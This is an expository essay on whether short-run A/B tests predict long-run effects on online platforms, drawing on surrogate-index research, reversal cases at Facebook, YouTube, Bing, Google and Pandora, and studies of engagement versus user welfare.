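Here τ is the size of the effect, ω is the variance of the outcome between users, z is the threshold for statistical significance (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test), and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If 90% of users normally stay, ω is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points then takes about 1.1 million users per group. Because τ is squared, detecting a change of 0.01 percentage points takes a hundred times as many users, or about 111 million per group.

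Suppose a platform launches 300 changes over a few years. Each raises clicks by 0.1%, which is easy to detect because clicks respond strongly to such changes, and lowers a slow outcome such as retention by 0.01%. The platform's tests cannot detect changes in the slow outcome smaller than 0.1%, so every test shows more clicks and no detectable drop in the slow outcome. If the effects compound, clicks rise by 35% and the slow outcome falls by about 3% (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.970). Each launch was reasonable given the evidence, and a review would find no error by any team.

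Small effects add up to a large loss only if most of them point the same way. If each launch were as likely to raise retention by 0.01% as to lower it by that much, 300 launches would typically change it by less than 0.2%. Losses accumulate when changes that raise clicks also tend to reduce retention, even slightly, because the platform then tends to lose some retention each time it chooses a change for its clicks.

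A holdout that gets none of the 300 changes would easily reveal the damage, since 3% is thirty times the detection limit, but not which changes caused it. The platform could reverse all 300 changes and lose whatever good they had done, or retest them one by one in experiments too small to tell which ones are harmful.

### The surrogate index

The best-known method for predicting long-run effects comes from economics. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run measurements into one prediction, on the principle that many measurements together are more likely than any single one to capture the whole effect. The method has four steps:

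1. Collect past records of people for whom both the short-run measurements and the long-run outcome are known.
2. Fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measurements. Its prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Run the new experiment for a short time and calculate the index for each participant.
4. Subtract the control group's average index from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

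Suppose that in a streaming service's records, six-month retention is 50%, plus 4 points for each day of use in the first week and 1 point for each film saved for later. In a new experiment, the control group averages 4.0 days and 3.0 saved films, so its predicted retention is 50 + 16 + 3 = 69%. The treatment group averages 4.1 days and 2.8 saved films, so its predicted retention is 50 + 16.4 + 2.8 = 69.2%. The service would therefore predict a gain of 0.2 points. It would have predicted a gain of 0.4 points from days alone and a loss of 0.2 points from saved films alone.

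*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. Treatment in the new experiment must be as good as randomly assigned, which an A/B test ensures. Prentice's condition must hold for the short-run measurements taken together. The relationship between those measurements and the outcome must also be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, which is called *comparability*. More measurements help capture effects that would bypass a single surrogate, but they do not remove a hidden common cause such as free time.

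Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. With employment rates from the first six quarters, they could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also checked the index against real outcomes, with favourable results. After the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. By contrast, a policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the firm's existing policy.

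The largest published check on a platform's own decisions comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 treatment groups, to test a surrogate index that predicted each user's average daily outcome over 63 days from the values for the first 14 days. Conclusions based on the index matched those from the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were also statistically significant improvements at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all such improvements. None of the changes that would have been launched was significantly harmful at 63 days.

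Zhang and colleagues argue that running more short experiments can make up for the improvements they miss. A team using two-week tests would need to run about 53% more experiments to achieve the same total gain as with two-month tests, but could in principle run up to four times as many.

These findings are good evidence that 14-day results predict 63-day results, at least for this kind of change at Netflix. However, most of the comparisons showed no significant effect at 63 days, so much of the agreement comes from cases where neither method found a significant effect. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average they predict. The findings are weaker evidence about longer periods, because both measurements would miss an effect that takes a year to develop, such as the decline in Facebook's holdout group.

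### What practitioners report

The experts at the 2026 workshop were less interested in sophisticated indices than the research literature might suggest. They broadly agreed that it is often hard to improve on an *autosurrogate*, which is the short-run effect on the metric of interest, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. For instance, one would use this week's effect on daily active users to predict the effect in six months. Autosurrogates do well partly because the experts usually judged a surrogate by whether it leads to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect.

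Autosurrogates, which use a metric's short-term value to predict its long-term value, can perform poorly. Monthly active users, for example, has no obvious equivalent in a one-week test. Rare events such as holiday bookings leave little to measure, so the platform needs other signs that people intend to book. Where revenue and engagement conflict in the short run, this week's revenue may be a bad guide to next year's. Autosurrogates can also perform poorly for new products and radical redesigns.

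A more elaborate index might do better in such cases, but managers lose trust in an index if nobody can explain why it moved. They also often know things about a change that no index includes, for example from interviews with users, and the participants thought it appropriate to adjust a forecast to reflect this knowledge.

Many participants doubted the assumptions behind indices based on ordinary usage records. Those from media platforms questioned whether analysts could adjust for the hidden common causes of short-run and long-run engagement. A 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora supports their doubts. Several standard statistical methods applied to ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-run effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations nevertheless reported that such indices usually led them to the same launch decisions as the real outcomes. The bias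 may not matter much if it changes the size of the predictions but rarely their sign. The indices also tend to have narrow confidence intervals, which account for statistical noise but not for the chance that the assumptions are false, so a wrong forecast can look precise.

Participants preferred to learn how early effects relate to late ones from past randomised experiments. At DoorDash, Hartog and colleagues find the earlier experiments whose effects over the first 20 days most resemble those of the new one, and use them to predict its effect on day 55. The main obstacle is a shortage of long experiments. A platform needs at least as many as its index has components, and those it has are unrepresentative because teams usually end experiments early when the results are very good or very bad. Platforms therefore have little information about how large effects develop, and especially little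 about harmful changes, so they have to assume that a surrogate predicts losses as well as it predicts gains.

A subtler problem is that chance differences between groups can make early gains seem to predict later ones. Suppose a platform divides users at random into hundreds of pairs of groups and treats everyone the same. In some pairs, one group will happen to contain more enthusiastic users, who are more active in the first week and also stay longer. Across the pairs, higher early activity will appear to go with higher retention, even though the platform changed nothing. The same false correlation appears in real experiments whose effects are small. Bibaut and colleagues remove it by splitting each experiment at random and measuring the early effect on one part and the late effect on the other, so that chance differences in one part are unrelated to those in the other.

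A surrogate can also stop working because people use it, which one participant called "metric gaming". Suppose that in past notification experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team told to raise day-7 engagement can send every user a notification every seven days. More people then open the app on day 7, but they do so because of the notification, not for the reasons that once linked day-7 engagement to day-60 engagement. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it would make even a surrogate that had passed every earlier check fail. For a related reason, participants generally thought that an index works only for the class of experiments it came from. An index learnt from notification experiments may be very misleading for ranking experiments, and can become outdated even for notifications as the changes being tested evolve.

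The participants believed that outright reversals are rare, but acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence about how effects develop over time. They recommended running at least a few long experiments, because without them a platform cannot check whether its surrogate works.

### What long-term holdouts cost

Long experiments are rare because engineers have to maintain an old version of the product alongside the new one, and users who keep the old version miss any improvements. The results also become harder to interpret as the team keeps changing the new version, because they reflect all the changes together. Even a perfectly run experiment cannot detect effects that reach both groups, such as publishers changing what they write for all users.

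When the change under test protects people, users in the holdout go without that protection. Olivia Carville reported such a case in Bloomberg Businessweek on 4 August 2026, in "TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature from Millions. One Died by Suicide." Her report drew on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023 that a court had sealed. Her follow-up article, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), explains that TikTok had developed a safeguard to break up streams of harmful content and withheld it from 10% of its US users, then about 15 million people. The document describes the decision as "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the safeguard changed the number of daily active users. The experiment ran for up to a year, according to *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026).

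In January 2022, TikTok randomly assigned a 16-year-old from New York to the control group, and he died by suicide within a month. TikTok's review of the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles and that almost 10% broke the company's rules. Comparing the control group with other users could show whether the safeguard reduced exposure to such videos, although a single death cannot show what it would have prevented. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok for the results of that comparison in a letter of 19 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accept that testing for effectiveness is common practice, but object that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement, included minors in the control group, and did not disclose that it was withholding the safeguard from some users when it announced in December 2021 that it was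 testing ways to avoid streams of such videos.

TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", especially teenagers, and that it continued to invest in detection systems and teams that remove rule-breaking content. It did not respond when Carville asked about the senators' letter. The statement does not address the reasons for the experiment. Removing rule-breaking content would have left most of the videos in the boy's feed, because the 73% with sad or troubled themes were within the rules.

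In October 2026, TikTok was also accused in a New York lawsuit of running secret "ghost" and "placebo" tests on thousands of children and teenagers who had tried to turn on a safety feature (The News International, *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments*, 2026). TikTok disputes the allegations (Tech Times UK, *TikTok Gave Kids Fake 'Placebo' Safety Buttons in Twisted Tests*, 2026).

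Without a control group, a platform cannot learn whether a safeguard works or how it affects retention. People in Facebook's holdout saw more clickbait for two years, but without the holdout no one would know that their activity eventually fell. A platform can still choose how many people to put in the control group, and for how long. If TikTok had withheld the safeguard from 1% of its US users instead of 10%, about 13.5 million fewer people would have gone without it, but the smallest effect the company could detect would have been about three times as large.

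## Cases where the long-run result reversed the short-run one

Few companies have followed an experiment long enough to see its result reverse, and fewer have let the outcome become public. The clearest cases concern the quality of feeds and notifications, and outsiders know about them from a leak, two books and a company blog post. Experiments on search results and advertising are better documented, but in most of them the effect changed size rather than direction.

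### Feeds and notifications

Facebook called its long-term group without the usual quality terms the "minimum integrity holdout". "Integrity" was its word for work against harmful and low-quality material. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to display advertisements, had the biggest impact. The group had about 0.4% more impressions after one month, according to a leaked internal document from 2019, but was less active after two years, according to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues cite both sources but do not say how large the later drop in activity was.

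The cause of the loss is also uncertain. If Facebook gave everyone else new quality terms during those two years, part of the apparent reversal is due to those terms rather than the original ones.

In an experiment, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. The investor John Doerr quotes this account from Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, in a management book. Companies are more likely to share such stories when they end well, so this one is weak evidence about how often watch time recovers.

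Facebook found a similar pattern when it began sending people only relevant notifications. Time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Facebook's analytics team described the experiment in a 2022 blog post, which Sigerson and colleagues summarise without giving figures.

A team at Instagram reported a related result, though without a reversal. Someone who was about to open the app anyway may well click on a notification, so a click does not always mean that the notification added a visit. The team therefore stopped choosing notifications by predicted clicks and chose those expected to add the most activity beyond what people would have done without them. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement (Meta, 2022).

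At YouTube and in the notification experiment, the changes showed an early loss but were good for the company in the long run. A manager who trusted a two-week test would have rejected them. The company would have missed an improvement, but its product would have been no worse than before. Only the integrity holdout shows the more dangerous pattern, in which an early gain hides a later loss.

### Search results

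A bug in an experiment once made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show some users very poor results. They made over 10% more distinct queries and brought in over 30% more revenue per person. Executives judged Bing by its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so on both counts the bug looked like a triumph. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people who do not find an answer search again, and that advertisements look more relevant beside bad results. They break the number of queries into three factors:

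queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an invented example, someone has 20 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 40 queries in all. If worse results raise this to 2.3 queries per session, the total rises to 46. If the person then loses patience and comes back for only 16 sessions a month, the total drops to about 37. Kohavi and colleagues conclude that a search engine should try to raise sessions per user, since satisfied people return, and that fewer queries per session are usually a good sign if people still complete their tasks.

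They inferred a later loss from this bug, rather than measuring it, by comparing the bug to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers. But Microsoft had also made Bing worse on purpose. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes an experiment that gave about half of 2.2 million users an older and less accurate ranking algorithm for 47 days in early 2011. Someone who searched for "yahoo email", for example, got Yahoo's home page first, followed by two pages of little use.

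Queries per session rose by about 2% on the first day and stayed about 1% higher for two weeks. Sessions per user also rose for three days, but then gradually fell. The difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks, by which time it was negative. The early rise in sessions may therefore have been chance. Kohavi and colleagues warn that early results often seem to show a trend where none exists. They calculate that even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the margin of error that applies after three weeks. The evidence for the rise in queries is much stronger, because that rise was significant from the first day.

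Over the whole experiment, users with the worse algorithm searched on only 0.3% fewer days and were no more likely to abandon Bing. The loss was small partly because the top few results often stayed the same, so many people hardly noticed. Song and colleagues therefore looked separately at about 5,000 users who first saw clearly worse results after the third week, and compared them with similar users in the control group. Their sessions fell by 5% within a few days and by as much as 20% at the worst point. They made more queries than the control group for about a week, then fewer. A growing share of their queries were ones that even a poor search engine can handle. Those that merely looked for a known site, such as "facebook", rose from about 40% of their queries to as much as 64%.

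Song and colleagues also tried to predict which users would search less in the following week. Predictions based on the number of sessions in earlier weeks were close to random guessing, while a model with 60 measures of clicks, queries and sessions was right 72% of the time. Changes in how much people clicked were the most informative. These were forecasts for individual users, whereas early values of a metric often predict the average effect of a change on that metric well. Still, signs of dissatisfaction appeared in how people searched before they appeared in how often they came back.

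Kohavi and colleagues describe another case, in which a bug gave users a very bad experience and their activity had still not fully returned to its earlier level three months later. After a different experiment, which ran for 47 days, the effect on sessions took about three weeks to fade. Both groups were recovering, so the harm was slow to reverse but not permanent.

### Advertising

Extra advertisements bring in money at once, while any damage to users' habits builds up gradually. Google has studied one such habit, *ads blindness*, in which people learn to ignore advertisements. It is hard to measure because a group that sees more ads will click differently today simply because its pages are different. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two ways round this problem:

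- After a long period with different ads, Google shows both groups the same pages. Any difference that remains must come from what the users experienced earlier.
- While the experiment is running, Google also shows the new ads to a fresh random sample of users each day. The long-term group and the fresh sample see the same kind of page that day, but only the long-term group has had time to learn.

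These studies usually lasted about three months. In ten of them, which varied the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the direction of this change depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, and of the pages those ads led to. Good ads made people more willing to click on later ones.

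Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing its advertising auction to account for the long-term impact of showing a given ad, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business, and that short tests might have supported showing more ads. This suggests that the long-run effect on revenue reversed the short-run one, but their summary gives no revenue figures, and all three worked on search advertising at Google.

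LinkedIn used a version of the same method and reached a different conclusion. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads on the mobile app from three posts to nine, with about a million members in each group. After three months, showing more ads still brought in more revenue. Members became less willing to click, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Most of the long-term effects were still changing when reported, and the least active members changed most slowly. A later reversal is therefore possible, though nothing in the results suggests one.

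The music service Pandora ran a much longer experiment, from June 2014 to April 2016, with almost 35 million listeners. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned listeners to three, four or six interruptions an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. Listeners heard fewer ads than planned because Pandora could not always find a suitable ad and the experiment covered only its mobile apps. The table shows the ads they actually heard per hour and, in brackets, their listening time in the final month, with the control group's average set to 100.

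| Interruptions per hour | 1 ad each | 1.5 ads each | 2 ads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 (101.8) | 3.2 (100.7) | 3.7 (99.8) |
| 4 | 3.1 (101.1) | 3.6 (99.8) | 4.3 (98.2) |
| 6 | 3.6 (99.9) | 4.3 (98.6) | 5.0 (97.1) |

Each extra ad per hour reduced listening on Pandora by about 2.1%. Most of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped listening, and only about 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used it. The effect was negative throughout, but it grew for a year and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, at about three times the size that a one-month experiment would have found.

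Even at full size, the loss in listening was small compared with the increase in advertising. One extra ad an hour meant about 28% more ads than the control group heard. If Pandora could sell the extra ads at the same price, its advertising revenue would rise by roughly 25% despite the lost listening. More ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. A second Pandora experiment, with over seven million users and 18 months of data, found that the effect on subscriptions levelled off in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025). A six-month test would have measured the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

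Intrusive ads can do more damage, and sooner. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* uses three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, with about 10 million people. It reports up to 6% less traffic from people who had seen such ads, a reduction that continued over sixty days. A normal two-week test could have caught this harm if it had measured traffic as well as revenue.

### How often reversals happen

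The experts at the 2026 workshop considered reversals rare. They thought published work probably overstates how common reversals are, because a reversal is more interesting than a result that stays the same. Sigerson and colleagues also cite research at Google that found short-run and long-run effects usually have at least the same direction.

Ranking by predicted engagement does not seem to generally drive people away in the long run. Several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and Cunningham and colleagues report that these users ended up less active than everyone else. On Facebook, time spent fell by 3% within ten days of a switch to a partly chronological feed and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a three-month experiment in 2020, it fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users in a chronological group that began in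 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These results make it hard to argue that engagement ranking is generally bad for the firms that use it, but they do not show what ranking by engagement alone would do, because the ordinary feeds also contained quality terms.

The best-known figure comes from Netflix, where two-week and two-month conclusions agreed 95% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues report that 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so someone who always predicted this would have been right that often without looking at any data. The absence of harmful launches in those tests is more informative than the agreement rate. Effects also seem fairly steady at DoorDash, where Hartog and colleagues found that the difference between the two groups generally varied much less from day to day than the underlying metric did.

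Two months is far too short to catch a decline like the one in Facebook's integrity holdout. It may also be too short for faster cases such as YouTube's, where watch time recovered somewhere between three weeks and three months.

Kohavi and colleagues wrote that they could not find any Microsoft experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other. This claim covers only reversals caused by novelty or by users getting used to a change, though it is often quoted as a general finding. It does not cover users who gradually lose trust in a search engine, and the same paper opens with the bug that raised revenue by 30%. A reversal also counts only if both the earlier and later results are significant. Kohavi and colleagues found that running a test longer hardly reduces the margin of error for sessions per user, because the differences between users grow along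 with the amount of data. A small reversal on that metric could easily happen without both results being significant.

Platforms reserve most long holdouts for their most important changes, which is one reason the changes tested in long experiments are not a random sample. Results are then more likely to become public if they are surprising or if companies are happy to share them. These biases do not all work in the same direction, and nobody has published data that would allow a reliable estimate of how often long-run results reverse short-run ones.

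An average reversal rate would also be a poor guide to any particular change if reversals are concentrated in a few kinds of change, as the experts at the workshop thought. As an invented example, suppose that a platform runs 10,000 tests a year and that 100 of them, or 1%, eventually reverse. If 500 of the tests affect the quality of content, and 80 of the reversals are among them, the rate is 16% for those tests and about 0.2% for the rest. A manager who applied the 1% average to a proposal to remove a clickbait penalty would badly underestimate the risk.

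Counting changes of sign also misses cases in which a growing loss overtakes a steady gain. Suppose extra ads raise a music service's revenue per hour of listening by 1% and reduce listening by 0.5% in the first month. Revenue is up by about 0.5%, so the service launches the change. If the loss of listening then triples, as Pandora's did, it reaches 1.5%, and revenue ends up about 0.5% lower than before. Someone who compared only the early and late effects on listening would record no reversal, because both were negative, even though the launch was a mistake.

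The experts are probably right that a short test usually shows the correct direction of an effect, at least for ordinary changes over a few months. The evidence is much weaker for effects that take a year or more, and it gives little reason to trust short tests of changes to content quality.

### Where reversals cluster, and the use of quality signals

The experts named three kinds of change for which reversals are more common. One is a change to signals of content quality or relevance, as in the Facebook, YouTube and Bing experiments. Another is "hyper-monetisation" in games, where a company earns more from its players for a while and then loses them. Sigerson and colleagues cite no published experiment on games, but heavy advertising works in a similar way.

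The third case is pricing, where the reversal can come from the timing of sales rather than any change in customers. On Airbnb, the best price for a night depends on how many days remain until the stay. Suppose a new pricing tool advises hosts to charge more for distant dates and lower the price as the date approaches. In the first weeks of a test, hosts who follow the advice lose early bookings, and the tool looks like a failure. Many of the rooms sell later, after a short test would have ended. Airbnb has found that this *lead-day bias* can give the short-run and long-run effects opposite signs, and its pricing experiments typically last four months.

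For content, the main remedy is to include quality scores in the ranking formula. This remedy is older than the experiments that now support it. *Showing More High Quality Content* (Kacholia, 2013), by a Facebook engineering manager, describes how the company surveyed thousands of people about what makes a post good and used the answers in a new ranking algorithm. The integrity holdout, which was running by 2019, therefore tested a remedy that Facebook had already adopted.

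Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms now give quality substantial weight and accept some loss of engagement, at least in the short run. To judge quality, Google pays people to rate search results according to written guidelines. YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. Facebook's measures have included how central a website is in the network of links between sites. Some platforms also look at who engages with a post, because posts that appeal to people with different views tend to score higher on quality.

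These scores matter because people often click most on low-quality material. Many participants in the earlier workshop had found a negative relationship between quality and engagement, especially for political and health content and for posts that people reshare many times. The relationship is hard to measure from the posts people see, because a feed that ranks by engagement plus quality will show a low-quality post only if its predicted engagement is very high. Among those posts, low quality will therefore tend to go with high engagement, even if quality and engagement are unrelated in the full pool. The participants still thought there was often enough evidence of a real conflict between the two.

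Platforms can also survey users about individual posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at that workshop did this, and some train models to predict the answers of users who weren't surveyed. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation. Adding such a signal can still improve a ranking otherwise based only on clicks.

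Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score raise retention significantly. There is little public evidence for this, mainly the integrity holdout and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. A quality score is also a proxy, whether it comes from paid raters, a trained model or a fixed rule, so publishers can learn to satisfy the score without improving their work. Nor can a platform find the right weight for the score with ordinary launch tests. If engineers adjust the weight every two weeks to maximise clicks, they will tend to reduce it, because giving quality more weight makes clicks fall immediately, while the benefit may take months to appear. Someone therefore has to prevent the weight from being reduced, based on a few long experiments or on judgement.

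Nearly all of these experiments measured the firm's own results. YouTube measured watch time, Pandora measured listening hours, Bing counted sessions, and Facebook judged its notification filter by time spent. People who return more often to a better search engine have probably gained something, but people who spend longer on Facebook may benefit from the extra time or regret it, and the figures would look the same. Facebook's long-running holdout of users who see no ads could provide more direct evidence. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis uses that group to study how advertising affects users' welfare, because its members had years to adjust their behaviour.

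## When engagement rises and users are worse off

In 2012 YouTube began maximising a combination of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. The combination was therefore a better proxy for the company's own results, but it is less clear whether viewers benefited. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn in *What are you optimizing for?* that moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

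In the reversals at Facebook and Bing, users eventually became less active, so a long enough experiment revealed the damage. But people can also keep returning for years to something that makes their lives worse, which keeps retention, watch time and revenue high. A longer experiment doesn't help, because it still measures only these quantities. Detecting the harm requires measuring welfare itself, and people disagree about what welfare means.

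### What people do, what they endorse and how their lives go

Evidence about what is good for users can come from what they do, what they say they want on reflection, or how their lives go, such as whether they sleep well or become depressed. These usually agree, but any two can conflict.

A nurse might come home from a late shift, watch comedy clips for an hour, and say the next morning that she would rather have read a novel. Stray and colleagues cite arguments from several fields that informed, considered judgements are better than immediate ones. Those arguments would favour her answer over her viewing. But people also describe themselves as they would like to be, and an hour of comedy may have been what she needed.

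A teenager with an eating disorder may follow dozens of accounts that post dieting videos and, when asked calmly, say she wants more. A platform that relied on either her behaviour or her stated preferences would show her videos that could make her ill. To override her, it has to claim to know better than she does, even though other people watch the same videos without harm.

People can also do things that make them feel worse without this showing that their lives are going badly. Reading about a war every evening may make a man sleep worse and also make him a better-informed voter. His answers to a mood questionnaire would indicate harm, but whether he is worse off depends on how much it matters to be informed, which can't be determined with any questionnaire.

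### A user with two selves

Platforms usually infer what users want from what users do, an assumption economists call *revealed preference*. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps or been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Their model shows how misreading behaviour in this way can harm users even when a platform cares only about making them happy.

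In the model, a user looks at items one at a time and has two selves. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the *moreishness* of the content. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it remains interested after each item with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

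A session then has two parts. For an average of 1/(1 − q) items the reflective self is interested and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but the impulsive self scrolls on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives:

- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

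The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected value is negative.

In an invented example, W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The user is interested in ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness, p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
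| Session length (items) | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| Value to the user | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As moreishness (p) rises to 0.83, sessions keep getting longer while the user gets less from each visit. At p = 0.9 a visit would be worth −4, so the user stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero value. A platform that stops just short of the point where people quit therefore never sees engagement fall.

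Better content can lengthen sessions by the same amount. If the platform raises q from 0.9 to about 0.93 and leaves p at 0, sessions also grow from 10 items to 14, but their value rises from 5 to 7. At p = 0.8, sessions of that length were worth 1. The platform can't tell from session length whether it has raised p or q, and both changes would win an A/B test on session length.

Moreish content can also be good. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.5p. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, falls back to 5 by p = 0.8, and is almost zero at p = 0.9, where sessions last 19 items. Up to p = 0.55, increasing engagement helps users, so the model does not support the view that all engagement is bad.

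The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which the nurse example makes debatable. It also assumes that users can predict what a visit is worth. If they can, they may end up worse off than with an earlier version of the feed, but never worse off than without the app, because they would stop opening it. But someone who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will keep opening the app, expecting to gain 4 from each visit and losing 4.

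### What ranking by engagement selects

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as posts get closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, people engage with them more on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Two groups of researchers have since tested parts of this claim from outside the platforms.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán, McCrosky and Stalinski, first circulated in 2022) reports an experiment in which several hundred participants installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random subset of them. These users spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and wrote less toxic content. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content attracts clicks by arousing curiosity, and that how much people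 engage with content need not match how much they benefit from it.

The experiment gives a platform that bases its decisions on two-week tests a reason to leave toxic posts up. It is weaker evidence about users' welfare. Six weeks may also be too short to show whether the lost engagement would have come back, as watch time did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos.

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They asked about 800 users to rate tweets that the algorithm had chosen for them and the latest tweets from the accounts they followed. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked a political out-group, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall,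 but not its political ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that when users were asked whether they wanted to see more tweets of each type, their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets.

Engagement ranking therefore served these users' stated preferences reasonably well on most subjects but badly on politics. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. It contained less anger and hostility but may have shown people more tweets from their own political side. Chronological feeds have drawbacks too. When Facebook and Instagram gave users chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

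### Habit, self-control and giving up social media

People who scroll more than they want to should be willing to limit themselves. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave some users a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use of social media and a few other apps. These users' use fell by about 16%, even though nobody paid them to set limits. The researchers paid other users to cut down for three weeks. Their use fell by 39% and was still below normal in the weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that past use had been increasing present use.

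Participants also underestimated how much they would use the apps later, so real users have less of the foresight that protects users in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They got this figure by fitting an economic model to the data, and it would change under other assumptions. If it is roughly right, users would rather have spent nearly a third of the time that platforms count as engagement doing something else.

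Deactivation experiments test whether people would be better off with no social media at all, which overuse of this kind doesn't show. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) describes one in which Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day. Well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, knowledge of the news fell, and after the experiment the group that had deactivated used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. Yet the typical participant had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for a month.

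If the $100 people demanded to give up Facebook measures what it is worth to them, they gain a great deal from it and should have been less happy without it, but the questionnaires suggest that giving it up improved their mood. Some of the $100 may reflect things that a mood scale leaves out, such as news and contact with friends, and some may reflect habit or the fact that everybody else was still on Facebook.

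*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run with Meta's cooperation before the 2020 presidential election. It compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. The six-week group scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations among about 20,000 Facebook users and 0.041 among about 15,000 Instagram users. The Facebook gain seemed to come mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram gain from women under 25.

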